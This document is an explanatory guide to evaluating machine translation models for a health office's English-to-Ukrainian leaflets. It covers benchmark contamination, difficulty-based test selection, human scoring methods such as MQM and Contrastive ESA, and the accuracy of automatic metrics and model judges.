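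The Japanese literary texts are two much older stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō, from 1938 and 1942. The organisers chose them partly because Aozora Bunko, an online archive of public-domain literature, had published them recently. A recent upload date does not make a text new, however, and a model could have learned the stories from another copy. The Chinese reference translations were new, so unless an earlier Chinese version exists, a model could have seen only the source. Evidence from Kocyigit and colleagues suggests that this risk is small.

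A public test set also stays new only for a while. The WMT 2025 sources and references are now online together, which is the worst kind of exposure for any model trained since. WMT (2026) scheduled its next set, with English into Ukrainian as one of the directions, for release on 18 June 2026. The office could use that set to test a model whose training data end before June, if it trusts the provider's stated date. But the planned domains are news, social media and spoken language. In 2025 the organisers chose domains that annotators without specialist knowledge could judge, which would have ruled out health leaflets.

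### Predicting difficulty from the source

Recent news can still be easy to translate, so the WMT 2025 organisers collected more text than they needed in three domains and kept the hardest part. Their method comes from *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), which defines a text's difficulty by the quality of its translation. If human raters give a system's translations of two texts 60 and 90 out of 100, the first text was harder for that system in that language. An estimator has to predict this score from the source text alone.

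The estimator used for WMT 2025, Sentinel-src-25, is a language model of moderate size that its developers trained on source texts and the scores human judges had given to their translations at earlier WMT conferences. The selection went as follows:

1. The organisers gathered a large pool of documents.
2. Sentinel-src-25 read each paragraph and predicted how good a translation of it would be.
3. The organisers averaged the predictions for all the paragraphs in a document.
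4. They kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality.
5. They read through these and threw out garbled or otherwise unusable texts.

The selection of speech sources started with about 2,700 videos per language and took one clip of 30 to 50 seconds from each. After the sampling, 90% of the clips were discarded, and a manual check removed about two thirds of the rest. The literary, educational and dialogue texts did not go through this procedure because there were too few to choose from.

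To see how well such predictions work, Proietti and colleagues compared them with human scores from WMT 2024. For each system, they ranked the texts by predicted and by actual difficulty and computed Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is the number of pairs of texts that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over systems and languages, the results were:

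| Way of predicting difficulty | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Sentinel-src-24 (same method, without the 2024 data) | 0.182 |
| Translating with four other models and scoring the results with XCOMET | 0.177 |
| Length of the text | 0.121 |
| Asking the language model Command A, with the target language named | 0.104 |
| Asking GPT-4o, with the target language named | 0.080 |
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |
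| Best possible with one prediction per text for all systems and languages | 0.224 |

A τ of 0.182 means that the estimator puts about 59 of every 100 pairs of texts in the right order, where guessing would get 50. This is weak but close to the limit for any method that gives each text a single score. The limit is low because different systems struggle with different texts. Even the difficulty rankings for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a τ of only 0.221 with each other. Selecting from a large pool can raise the average difficulty of a test set, but it does not reliably find the documents on which a particular model will fail.

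Why a text is hard also matters. Speech was the most difficult domain at WMT 2025, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute mainly to mistakes in the automatic transcripts. A system that handles faulty transcripts well has an advantage in that domain, but this doesn't help an office that translates clean, edited leaflets.

### Two benchmarks built to be hard

HardMTBench, by Li and colleagues, covers Chinese and English in 12 specialised domains, one of them healthcare. The researchers started from 108,554 existing sentence pairs, and filtering by subject and quality left 84,566. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each pair from 0 to 100 for the specialist knowledge it requires (D), the difficulty of translating it (F) and the correctness of its reference translation. It also listed the technical terms, from which the researchers computed a density score T. After dropping pairs with poor references or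 unsuitable subjects, they ranked the remaining 79,792 by hardness:

H = 0.4 D + 0.4 F + 0.2 T

They took the top 833 or 834 from each domain, which gave 10,000 pairs for use in both directions. From Chinese into English, the gap between the best and worst of the 22 systems doubled from 7.9 points on FLORES to 15.7 on these texts, measured by GEMBA-DA, a score assigned by a language model. GPT-5.5 fell from 94.9 to 91.4 and Microsoft Translator from 89.4 to 77.8. The order of the systems changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two test sets.

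Texts predicted to be hard can still get high quality scores. Healthcare had the third-highest hardness score of the 12 domains, but its translations also had the third-highest average quality score, 90.6. But only 61% of the annotated terms appeared in the translations in the expected form. Some of the others were probably acceptable synonyms, but translations can score well overall and still contain wrong terms. Since Li and colleagues built the set from existing pairs, its texts may be hard without being new. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped choose the texts and was then one of the systems tested on them.

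The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) relies on people to find difficult texts. The release includes contributions up to 1 September 2026. A contributor enters a text and a correct translation, and the platform shows translations of the same text from up to ten systems. The contributor then writes one or more rules that a correct translation must satisfy, and a language model checks every translation against them. The benchmark accepts an example only if all but two of the systems break a rule and the human translation passes. A second contributor who knows both languages reviews the example for fairness.

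One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although sharing a men's record implies that they are men. The first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, and 90 of the examples involve translation from or into Ukrainian. Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 of the most difficult text examples. When the open-weight model Gemma 4 checked the translations against the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 43.7% of the examples, GPT-5.6 Sol 34.5% and Google Translate 2.9%.

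The contributors kept only examples on which most of the systems shown to them had failed, so the low scores of those ten systems are partly a result of this selection. But 19 of the tested models had never appeared on the platform, and the best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 21%. The human translations passed 99.1%, but a high score was expected because the same person wrote the translation and the rules.

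The researchers also showed the models human-written rules before translation, which raised the average pass rate from 7.3% to 89.8%. Rules that the models wrote for themselves raised it only to 13.0%. Some of the human rules more or less stated the answer. Still, the models could usually produce an acceptable translation once someone had pointed out the problem, but they seldom noticed it themselves. The office can therefore name known dangers in its prompt, as long as it also tests on dangers that the prompt does not mention.

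### Do hard texts matter for ordinary leaflets?

One objection to such benchmarks is that few people need to translate sentences like these. One example in the Last Translation Benchmark is an English sentence written without vowels, to be translated into German without vowels. Metaphors, cultural references and words with several meanings are among the most common difficulties in the collection, and a good health leaflet avoids most of them. Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and say that it does not estimate typical quality. In a smaller study, they asked bilingual annotators to rate translations before and after reading the rules. The human translations' score rose from 81.4 out of 100 to 90.8, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 77.0 to 68.1. This suggests that, without the rules, readers would have given some of the failures little weight, or perhaps not noticed them.

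The objection is right about the scores. A model that passes 44% of these examples does not mistranslate 56% of ordinary sentences, and the office should not choose a model by its rank on puns and slang. But the office should still test more than typical text. Most sentences in a leaflet are easy, such as "Wash your hands with soap", and an average over hundreds of them can hide one wrong dosing interval. A set of ordinary leaflets may also contain so few risky sentences that a dangerous model passes by luck.

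The office needs difficult test paragraphs like those in its own leaflets, and it needs to score them separately. Suppose a model makes serious errors in 2 of 240 ordinary paragraphs and in 6 of 30 difficult ones. The error rates are 0.8% and 20%, but the combined rate is 3%, which describes neither kind of text and would change if the office added a larger number of difficult paragraphs.

### The office's test set

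The office has already used three of its 40 leaflets to choose a prompt, so those are out. It also excludes any leaflet that has ever appeared in Ukrainian, because a model may have seen the pair. From the rest it builds the following set (all figures are illustrative):

| Part | Texts | How the office chooses them | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 leaflets written or thoroughly revised since October 2026 and not yet published, about 240 paragraphs | Four each on vaccination, fevers and drinking water, regardless of difficulty | Estimating how good a normal leaflet will be |
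| Hard | 30 paragraphs spread over six leaflets written for the test, which the office will never publish | Staff write in dangers they know from experience | Finding serious errors and comparing models |
| Reserve | Four more unpublished leaflets, two of them with hard paragraphs | Same methods, set aside before testing | Testing a replacement when the provider retires the model |

The hard paragraphs contain maximum doses, minimum intervals, exceptions ("unless the child is under three months"), double negatives and ambiguous words such as "drops", which can be a medicine or a fall in temperature. They appear inside complete leaflets because the office sends its leaflets whole. Staff finish writing them before seeing any model's output, because collecting sentences that one candidate had failed on would unfairly make it look worse than its rivals. Staff could also run the Sentinel estimator,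 which anyone can download, over old leaflets for ideas, but its correlation is so weak that they should not use its scores to overrule a nurse who knows which instructions parents misread.

For each hard paragraph, the employee who reads Ukrainian writes a rule in advance, following the Last Translation Benchmark. One rule might be: "The translation must make four hours the shortest permitted gap between doses. It must not tell parents to give a dose every four hours." A rule like this is easier to apply consistently than a general impression of quality. It covers only one specific danger, so the employee still has to read the rest of the paragraph for other errors.

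If the office wants reference translations, a human translator should write them from scratch. Correcting a draft from one of the candidate models would be cheaper, but the result would resemble that model's wording and favour it in any comparison. The office keeps the references in a folder that it never uses for API requests, and it sends the source texts only to providers whose terms rule out training on them.

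The office publishes its ordinary leaflets in English and Ukrainian on its website, where later models may learn the two versions as pairs. It should therefore record each leaflet's publication date and replace that leaflet in the test set with a new one before testing a model trained after that date.

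## Scoring translations with human judges

Once its test set is ready, the office needs someone who reads both languages to judge the models' translations. Researchers long asked such judges to give each translation a single score, a method called direct assessment. But a score of 70 out of 100 doesn't show whether a translation is clumsy or dangerous, and two judges who disagree have no specific errors to discuss. Newer methods ask judges to mark the errors, either instead of scoring the translation or before scoring it.

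### MQM: a penalty for each error

Under MQM, which Lai and Li's translators applied to newspaper editorials, an expert works through a text as follows:

1. The annotator reads a segment of the source, typically a sentence or a paragraph, next to its translation.
2. They mark the exact words that are wrong.
3. They assign each error to a category, such as mistranslation, omission, terminology or style.
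4. They rate its severity. A major error changes the meaning or could mislead the reader, while a minor one does little harm.
5. A program converts the marks into penalty points, usually 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. A system's score is its average penalty per segment, so lower is better.

Suppose a fever leaflet contains this paragraph: "Wait at least four hours before the next dose. Give no more than four doses in 24 hours. Call a doctor if the fever lasts longer than three days." A model translates the first sentence as *Давайте слідуючу дозу кожні чотири години*, which means "Give the next dose every four hours". Its second sentence has the right meaning but contains a nonstandard phrase, and its third is correct. (The paragraph, the translation and the scores are illustrative.)

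| Marked words | Problem | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *кожні чотири години* | "Every four hours" instead of "at least four hours" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| *слідуючу* | Nonstandard word for "next"; the standard one is *наступну* | Style | Minor | 1 |
| *на протязі* | Nonstandard phrase for "within"; the standard word is *протягом* | Style | Minor | 1 |

The paragraph gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 penalty points, the same as a paragraph with seven clumsy phrases and no wrong instruction. But a parent who followed the wrong instruction and gave a dose every four hours would give six a day, two more than the maximum. The office therefore counts major errors of meaning separately, using the list of errors.

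### ESA: mark the errors, then give a score

Error Span Annotation (ESA) leaves out error categories, which take time and training to assign. The annotator marks each error as major or minor and then scores the segment from 0 to 100. The score isn't calculated from the marks, but the annotator has looked for specific errors before choosing it. For WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used ESA for most language pairs and kept MQM for two, English into Korean and Japanese into Chinese.

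Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, revised the instructions. Their annotators choose scores in steps of five and have a description for each part of the scale:

| Score | Quality of the translation | Work it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | Full meaning, natural wording | Little or no proofreading |
| 65–80 | Nearly full meaning, some awkwardness | Light proofreading |
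| 45–60 | Main ideas, with noticeable errors or gaps | Substantial revision |
| 25–40 | Part of the meaning, with frequent errors that confuse the message | A major rewrite |
| 0–20 | Wrong meaning, or large parts missing or incoherent | A new translation |

The fever paragraph is hard to place on this scale. The office's reader marks one major and two minor errors and gives it 45, because most of the advice is right but nobody could use it without revision. A colleague who marks the same errors might decide that a wrong dosing interval violates the meaning, and give it 15.

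### Contrastive ESA: several translations side by side

An annotator who sees one translation at a time may judge the fifth version of a leaflet more or less strictly than the first. Contrastive ESA puts several versions on the screen together:

1. The annotator sees a source document, split into segments, with several translations next to it in shuffled order.
2. They mark the major and minor errors in each translation.
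3. They give every translated segment its own score on the scale above.
4. They can go back to earlier screens and change their marks, for example after noticing a type of error that they had missed.

Annotators score the translations rather than ranking them, so researchers can simply average the scores. If annotators only ranked the translations on the screen, a system that often appeared beside strong ones would look worse than it is, and researchers would need a statistical model to correct for this. Appearing beside strong translations still lowers a translation's score, but Zouhar and colleagues found this effect to be very small. A translation's position on the screen also made little difference.

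The researchers tested the method on 97 segments from WMT 2025, translated from English into Japanese by ten systems, one of which was a professional human translator. Other professional translators scored the results with one, two, three or four translations on the screen, and no annotator saw the same document with different numbers of translations. Two sets of annotators scored everything, and two of the translations appeared twice to check how consistent each annotator was. Both kinds of disagreement in the table are average gaps in points on the 100-point scale.

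| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two annotators | Gap between one annotator's two scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Showing three translations together cut the time per segment by 31% and brought the annotators' scores three points closer together. It didn't make individual annotators more consistent, since the change from 9.7 to 10.5 is within the margin of error. The time saved depended on the material. News articles, which are closest to a leaflet, took 43.0 seconds per segment instead of 81.1, while screenshots of social media posts took as long as before.

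In the last column, annotators who saw three translations marked about a fifth fewer errors than those who saw one. Zouhar and colleagues had expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help annotators find mistakes in the next. The annotators may have become more selective, or they may have missed some errors. In a smaller experiment, different annotators used the revised instructions with only one translation on the screen. They marked 3.5 errors per segment, compared with 2.8 under the original ESA, and took 167 seconds instead of 151. Contrastive ESA therefore suits comparing models, but an office looking for a wrong dose should also check its riskiest paragraphs one at a time.

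### How much to trust one judge

A gap of 17 points is still large, since it can separate "light proofreading" from "substantial revision". Other evidence suggests that such gaps are normal. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on the Chinese company Tencent's translation models, Zheng, Li and colleagues had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points. Experts then revised the scores and averaged them to decide which of two translations of the same text was better. On average, a single annotator agreed with that verdict in 54.7% of pairs, and the best annotator agreed in 61.3%. Random guessing would agree in 50%, leaving ties aside. The translations may have been close in quality, and the researchers were arguing for their own automatic judge. However, the verdicts came partly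 from the annotators' own scores, which should have made agreement easier.

The company Cohere trained a model to find translation errors. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that training only on errors that humans had marked barely improved the model, and they suspect that the annotators were inconsistent.

More judges reduce the noise. If ten people's scores for a paragraph have a standard deviation of 15.6, the average of four people's scores has a standard deviation of about 7.8. Scoring more paragraphs also averages out random disagreement, but even 240 paragraphs won't correct for a judge who is always ten points stricter than others. This bias matters little when the same person scores every model, but it prevents meaningful comparison between scores from different people.

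The office has only one employee who reads Ukrainian well. Scoring three models on the 240 ordinary and 30 hard paragraphs takes 810 judgements. At the speeds in the Japanese experiment, that is about 12 hours if she sees three translations at once and 17.5 hours if she sees one at a time. She shouldn't know which model wrote which translation, especially if she helped to choose the prompts. The office can repeat about 20 translations without telling her to measure how much her scores change. It should also pay a second reader, preferably a Ukrainian-speaking nurse, to check the hard paragraphs one translation at a time, which would take about two hours. Where the two disagree about a major error, they should discuss the wording and record a decision, because averaging their scores would hide the disagreement.

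### Dynamic sampling: more judgements for the leading systems

An evaluation with dozens of systems needs far more judgements, and an even split gives as many to hopeless systems as to contenders. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, propose choosing which system to score next while the evaluation is running. In its simplest form, this dynamic sampling works as follows:

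1. Annotators score every system on the same few segments.
2. A program ranks the systems by their average scores so far.
3. It draws a system at random, with a chance proportional to 1 divided by the system's rank.
4. Annotators score that system on the next segment for which it has no score yet.
5. The program updates the ranking and draws again, until the budget runs out.

With four systems, the chances are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, instead of 25% each. A system that did badly on the first few segments through bad luck still gets some judgements and can move up.

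This version ignores how far apart the systems are. If the leader is well ahead, further judgements of its translations are largely wasted. The researchers' second version therefore estimates how likely it is that two systems are in the right order:

P = Φ( |m₁ − m₂| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) )

Here m is a system's average score, s is the standard deviation of its scores and n is the number of segments scored. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. Suppose two systems have each been scored on 100 segments, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. If their averages differ by 2 points, the probability that they are in the right order is 76%. With 400 segments each, it rises to 92%. If the averages differ by 10 points, it is above 99.9% after 100 segments, and the money is better spent on scoring other systems. The program picks the system for which one more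 score would add most to the certainty of the ranking, giving more weight to the top places.

Systems scored on different segments are hard to compare because some segments are more difficult than others. Suppose system A scores 80 on an easy segment and 60 on a hard one, while system B is scored only on the hard one and gets 65. A's average is 70 and B's is 65, yet B did better on the only segment they share. Researchers can correct for this by treating each score as the sum of the system's quality, the segment's difficulty and random noise. From the three known scores, they would estimate that B would have scored 85 on the easy segment, for an average of 75.

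In simulations on WMT translation data, dynamic sampling ranked the leading systems more accurately than dividing the same number of judgements evenly among the systems. The order further down is less certain, so a buyer who wants to know whether a cheap model in eighth place is better than one in tenth would learn more from an even split.

A simple version of dynamic sampling is enough for the office, which has three candidates. The office could score all three on 60 ordinary paragraphs and drop one that is clearly behind. It should still run every remaining model on all 30 hard paragraphs, because dynamic sampling uses average scores, which can hide a rare, dangerous mistake.

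### WMT's human rankings in 2025 and 2026

WMT 2025 covered 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers collected translations from the other 24, which were general-purpose models and online translation services. Professional annotators judged about half of the 30 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems for each pair into groups whose scores were too close to separate statistically. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 pairs, more than any other system. The professional human translation was in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs.

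Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small specialised system, was in the top group for 10 language pairs within its category, which limited model size. However, it did much worse with human judges than its near-perfect record on automatic metrics had suggested. The organisers also ran six specialised test suites, which showed that even the best systems had trouble with technical terms and with grammatical gender in some languages. Both matter in a Ukrainian health leaflet, where past-tense verbs and adjectives show gender.

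WMT (2026) announced a new method for that year. Human annotators would judge every working system using contrastive evaluation and dynamic sampling, and automatic metrics would no longer decide which systems humans judged. The plan covered 23 language pairs. Each text came with instructions, such as a request for formal language or a list of required terms, and ignoring them counted as a translation error. Human judges therefore need to see the instructions as well as the source. Judges of the office's translations likewise need to see its prompt, which includes the instruction "plain, polite Ukrainian".

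The findings appeared in October 2026, and the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists them under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Differences between the 2025 and 2026 rankings may reflect the new method as well as newer models. The choice of systems also changed, because the organisers planned to include fewer closed models for most language pairs. In a footnote to *North Small Translate*, Kocmi and colleagues disclose that the main author of Cohere's entry also helps to organise the task.

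Some of the scores that companies publish for the 2026 texts come from model judges rather than people. Cohere reports 83.6 out of 100 for its model, and Zheng and colleagues report 85.6 for one of Tencent's.

Human judges are hardest to replace for languages with little written text, which researchers call low-resource languages. The 2026 plan added Ladin and Ligurian, both spoken in Italy, and Northern Sámi. Tencent left all three out of its comparison. Cohere's experience suggests why automatic judging is risky for low-resource languages. When its developers trained their model with a language model's scores as the reward, translation into a few of these languages got worse, and they blame the judge's weakness in those languages. Participants also tried methods that most teams had abandoned for larger languages, such as building a Northern Sámi system from dictionaries and hand-written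 translation rules. A model's place in the Ukrainian or German ranking is poor evidence of how well it translates into Ladin, so an office that needs a low-resource language should find a competent reader of it before choosing a model.

### When a system outscores the human translation

In nine of the 15 language pairs at WMT 2025, at least one system scored higher than the human translation by a statistically significant margin. Professional agencies had supplied most of the human translations, and it is unlikely that all nine were bad. An office that orders a translation at ordinary rates cannot assume it will be better than the best model's. But a lower score than a model's in one of these tests does not necessarily mean the translator is less skilled.

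A reference translation is one translator's version of a text, made with the time and instructions they had. In WMT's 2024 English–Ukrainian evaluation, three systems scored higher than the reference, which may have been weak. A single reference cannot show how much better another translator would have done, or the same translator with another day to revise.

The human translation's rank can also depend on how the annotators work. In the Japanese experiment, annotators scored the same ten translations in all four arrangements. The table gives the average scores of the five translations that scored highest when annotators saw one translation at a time. The last column gives the human translation's rank among all ten.

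| Translations on screen | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Algharb (a WMT entry) | Command A Translate | Claude 4 | Human translator | Human translator's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 5th |
| 2 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 | Tied 4th |
| 3 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 81.3 | 3rd |
| 4 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 3rd |

When annotators saw one translation at a time, the human translator scored 4.9 points below Gemini and also below Claude. When they saw four together, the gap to Gemini was 1.4 points and the human scored above Claude. Perhaps an unusual but correct choice of words looks like a mistake until the annotator sees the alternatives, though the experiment did not test this. Some of the difference may also be chance, given how much annotators disagree. A report that Claude "beat a professional translator" would be true only for the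 scores given one translation at a time.

All the scores in the table are higher in the later rows than in the first. Gemini's translation scored five points higher when the annotators saw two translations instead of one, although its text was the same. When the office tests a replacement model next year, it should therefore keep the same number of translations on the screen, or it may mistake the effect of the new arrangement for an improvement in the model.

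Judges also overlook errors, which can favour fluent machine translation. For example, annotators for the Last Translation Benchmark lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only after they had read the rules for a correct translation. A wrong dosing interval in fluent Ukrainian is easy to miss unless the reader is looking for it. WMT 2025 avoided specialist subjects, so its results provide little evidence about translating medical instructions. With such instructions, a skilled translator might also notice that "drops" is ambiguous and phone the author.

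From 2026, a WMT reference may not be a translation that a person wrote from scratch. WMT encouraged its translators to start from machine output and correct it, and planned no human reference for many language pairs. In its description of the automatic scoring task, WMT (2026) adds that a program selected and reviewed some of the references. A model that outscores such a reference may therefore only have beaten another model's output that a person had corrected.

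A useful comparison would include more than one translator, so the office could ask two experienced medical translators to translate four of its test leaflets from scratch, with the same brief as the models and enough time to revise. The reader would then score their versions mixed in with the models', without knowing which were which, and the nurse would count the major errors of meaning. Suppose the best model averages 88 and the two translators 84 and 90, but the model gets two dosing instructions wrong and the translators none (again, illustrative figures). The model's average would fall between the translators' averages, but the office would still have to correct the model's leaflets before giving them to parents.

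## Scoring translations with automatic metrics and model judges

The office's reader needs at least 12 hours to score three models, and she would have to start again for every new prompt or replacement model. A program can score the same translations in minutes. The program can be an automatic metric, which computes a score by a fixed procedure, or a model judge, which is a general-purpose language model told to grade translations. Neither kind of score is very informative until someone has compared it with scores from competent people.

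### Counting shared words

The oldest metrics compare a translation with a reference translation. BLEU finds the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference (p₁), then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄). For a translation of c words and a reference of r words:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter. Without B, a system could raise its score by leaving out words it was likely to get wrong.

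Suppose a human translator and two models translate the instruction to leave at least four hours between doses (an illustrative example):

| Version | Ukrainian text | Meaning | Words shared | Word pairs shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | *Давайте наступну дозу не раніше ніж через чотири години* | Give the next dose no sooner than four hours later | | | |
| Model 1 | *Давайте наступну дозу кожні чотири години* | Give the next dose every four hours | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 43 |
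| Model 2 | *Між дозами має минути щонайменше чотири години* | At least four hours must pass between doses | 2 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 16 |

The scores, out of 100, use only single words and word pairs. Full BLEU would be zero for both translations because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. Testers normally avoid this problem by adding up the counts over a whole test set. The dangerous translation scores higher than the safe one because it repeats more of the reference's wording. chrF compares sequences of characters instead, so *дозами* partly matches *дозу* in the reference. This helps with languages like Ukrainian, where word endings change, but the dangerous translation would still score higher.

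### Learning from human scores

Trained metrics are trained to predict the score a person would give. COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a neural network computes a score from all three. This means it can give a high score to a correct translation that shares few words with the reference. Its developers trained it mainly on human scores from WMT conferences between 2017 and 2019. MetricX-25 also predicts human scores but uses a larger model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Its developers trained it first on single scores from human judges and then on a mixture that included MQM penalties.

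Other trained metrics, such as COMETKiwi-22, use only the source and the translation, an approach called quality estimation. The office could run such a metric on every new leaflet, whereas BLEU needs a human translation of each one.

### Model judges since 2023

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) traces how prompts for model judges developed. GEMBA (2023) asked GPT models for a single score. GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM, from the same year, asked for a list of errors, and EAPrompt had the model analyse the errors step by step. GEMBA V2 (2025) scores each segment ten times with GPT-4.1 mini and combines the results to reduce random variation.

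Kim and colleagues' own system, FACET, splits the work into three requests to GPT-4.1 mini:

1. For accuracy, the model receives a source segment and its translation, and looks for changed, missing or invented content.
2. For fluency, it receives only the translation, so that questions of meaning do not distract it from the language.
3. For consistency, it receives the whole translated document and looks for names and terms that change along the way.
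4. A program collects the errors, which the model has rated from 1 to 4, and subtracts the ratings from zero. Errors rated 2, 1 and 3 give a score of −6.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, instead prompt GPT-5.4 to score up to 20 segments at a time without listing errors or giving reasons. Scoring the WMT 2026 test data took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens. This is cheap for a large competition, but the office's reader gets no list of errors or reasons to check.

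### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers evaluate a metric by comparing its scores with human ones. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that the metric puts in the same order as people do. Four systems form six pairs. Suppose they receive these average scores (illustrative figures):

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 81 |
| B | 84 | 86 |
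| C | 79 | 83 |
| D | 70 | 74 |

The metric ranks A, B and C above D, and B above C, as the human judges do, but it wrongly ranks B and C above A. Its pairwise accuracy is 4/6, or 67%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing, yet a buyer who relied on it would choose B instead of A, the system the judges ranked best.

Pairwise accuracy treats a near tie like a wide gap. Since 2024, WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how certain the human and metric rankings are. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on each set of scores gives a p-value near 0 if the scores strongly favour the first system, near 1 if they strongly favour the second and near 0.5 if they favour neither. The metric's score for the pair is 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|. If the human scores clearly favour the first system (p = 0.03) and the metric's scores favour neither (p = 0.50), the metric gets 0.53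 rather than 0 or 1.

### What WMT found in 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics and judges on the output of around 20 translation systems per language pair. The 16 pairs included English into Ukrainian, and 14 of the pairs had reference translations. For 2026, WMT (2026) switched to human scores collected through contrastive evaluation. *Hy-MT3* reprints some of the 2026 results, averaged over eight priority directions, none of them into Ukrainian.

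| Metric or judge | Ranking systems, 2025 | Single segments, 2025 | Ranking systems, 2026 | Single segments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model as judge (GPT-4.1, then Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 (no reference) | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The system columns give soft pairwise accuracy. The segment columns use a different measure in each year. For 2025, they show how often the metric ordered two translations of the same segment as a person did, counting ties. For 2026, they show a correlation between differences in score.

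In both years a general-purpose model with no reference ranked systems better than any of the older metrics in the table. But in 2025 GPT-4.1 was worse than chrF at choosing between two translations of the same segment, and Claude 4 scored only 0.352. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and cannot fully explain it, though the texts were unusually long and difficult. By 2026 the leading judges were well ahead of the older metrics on segments too. A more elaborate prompt added little. Tencent's TransRubric, which has the judge check a list of criteria, scored 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems with the same Gemini model, and its developers already had the official results to compare against.

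COMETKiwi-22, a metric that many developers use to filter translations, performed badly. It ranked systems slightly less well than a control metric that the organisers included in 2025 (0.526 against 0.572). The control receives only the translation, so it cannot check whether the translation matches the source.

Poor references can also make metrics less reliable. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where human judges ranked the reference alone in first place with pairs where they ranked it low. With low-ranked references, chrF's agreement with human judges was 0.15 lower, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower. The languages also differed, so the references may not explain the whole difference. If a 2026 reference is corrected or selected machine output, a high chrF score against it may only mean that two systems produced similar wording. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a reference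 set selected from machine output, which human annotators then scored as if it were another competing system.

Lavie and colleagues also worked out how far apart two systems' scores must be before human judges are likely to agree on which is better. For 80% confidence, the gap must be at least 3.0 points on BLEU, 2.8 on chrF, 1.7 on COMET-22 (on a scale of 100) or 6.1 on GPT-4.1's scores. A gap of 0.87 BLEU is usually enough to pass a significance test on BLEU, but passing shows only that the metric would probably score the same system higher again. People may still see no difference. When Hendy and colleagues tested translation into Ukrainian, Microsoft's translator and the GPT model were 0.7 COMET-22 points apart, which is too small a gap by these thresholds to settle which was better. The thresholds combine data from many languages, and Lavie and colleagues warn against using them in place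 of a proper test.

### Finding the errors

The office needs to know where a translation is wrong more than it needs a score. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (October 2026) tested how well judges mark individual errors. They took 300 English segments from WMT 2024 and 2025, with two Russian translations of each, and three professional linguists marked the errors in all 600 translations. Two linguists' marks served as the standard, and the third linguist's marks were compared with it to show how well an expert would do.

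Recall is the share of the marked errors that a judge finds, and precision is the share of the judge's own marks that are correct. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. "Better translation chosen" is the share of the 300 pairs in which the judge preferred the same translation as the experts.

| Judge | F1, all errors | Recall, severe errors | Better translation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
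| Third expert | 45.5% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Native speakers without translation training, comparing versions | 42.8% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Original WMT annotators | 20.6% | 26.6% | 42.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL, a trained metric | 24.3% | 33.5% | 58.3% |
| GEMBA-MQM prompt with GPT-5.4 | 31.3% | 45.0% | 58.7% |
| The researchers' prompt with GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 74.7% | 67.0% |
| Three models, with a fourth request to merge their lists | 52.1% | 82.0% | 69.3% |

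The merged judges found more severe errors than the third expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost, but were worse at choosing the better translation. Even experts agreed with each other on fewer than half of the errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) likewise found that models sometimes agree with people as much as people agree with each other, and that agreement is low in both cases.

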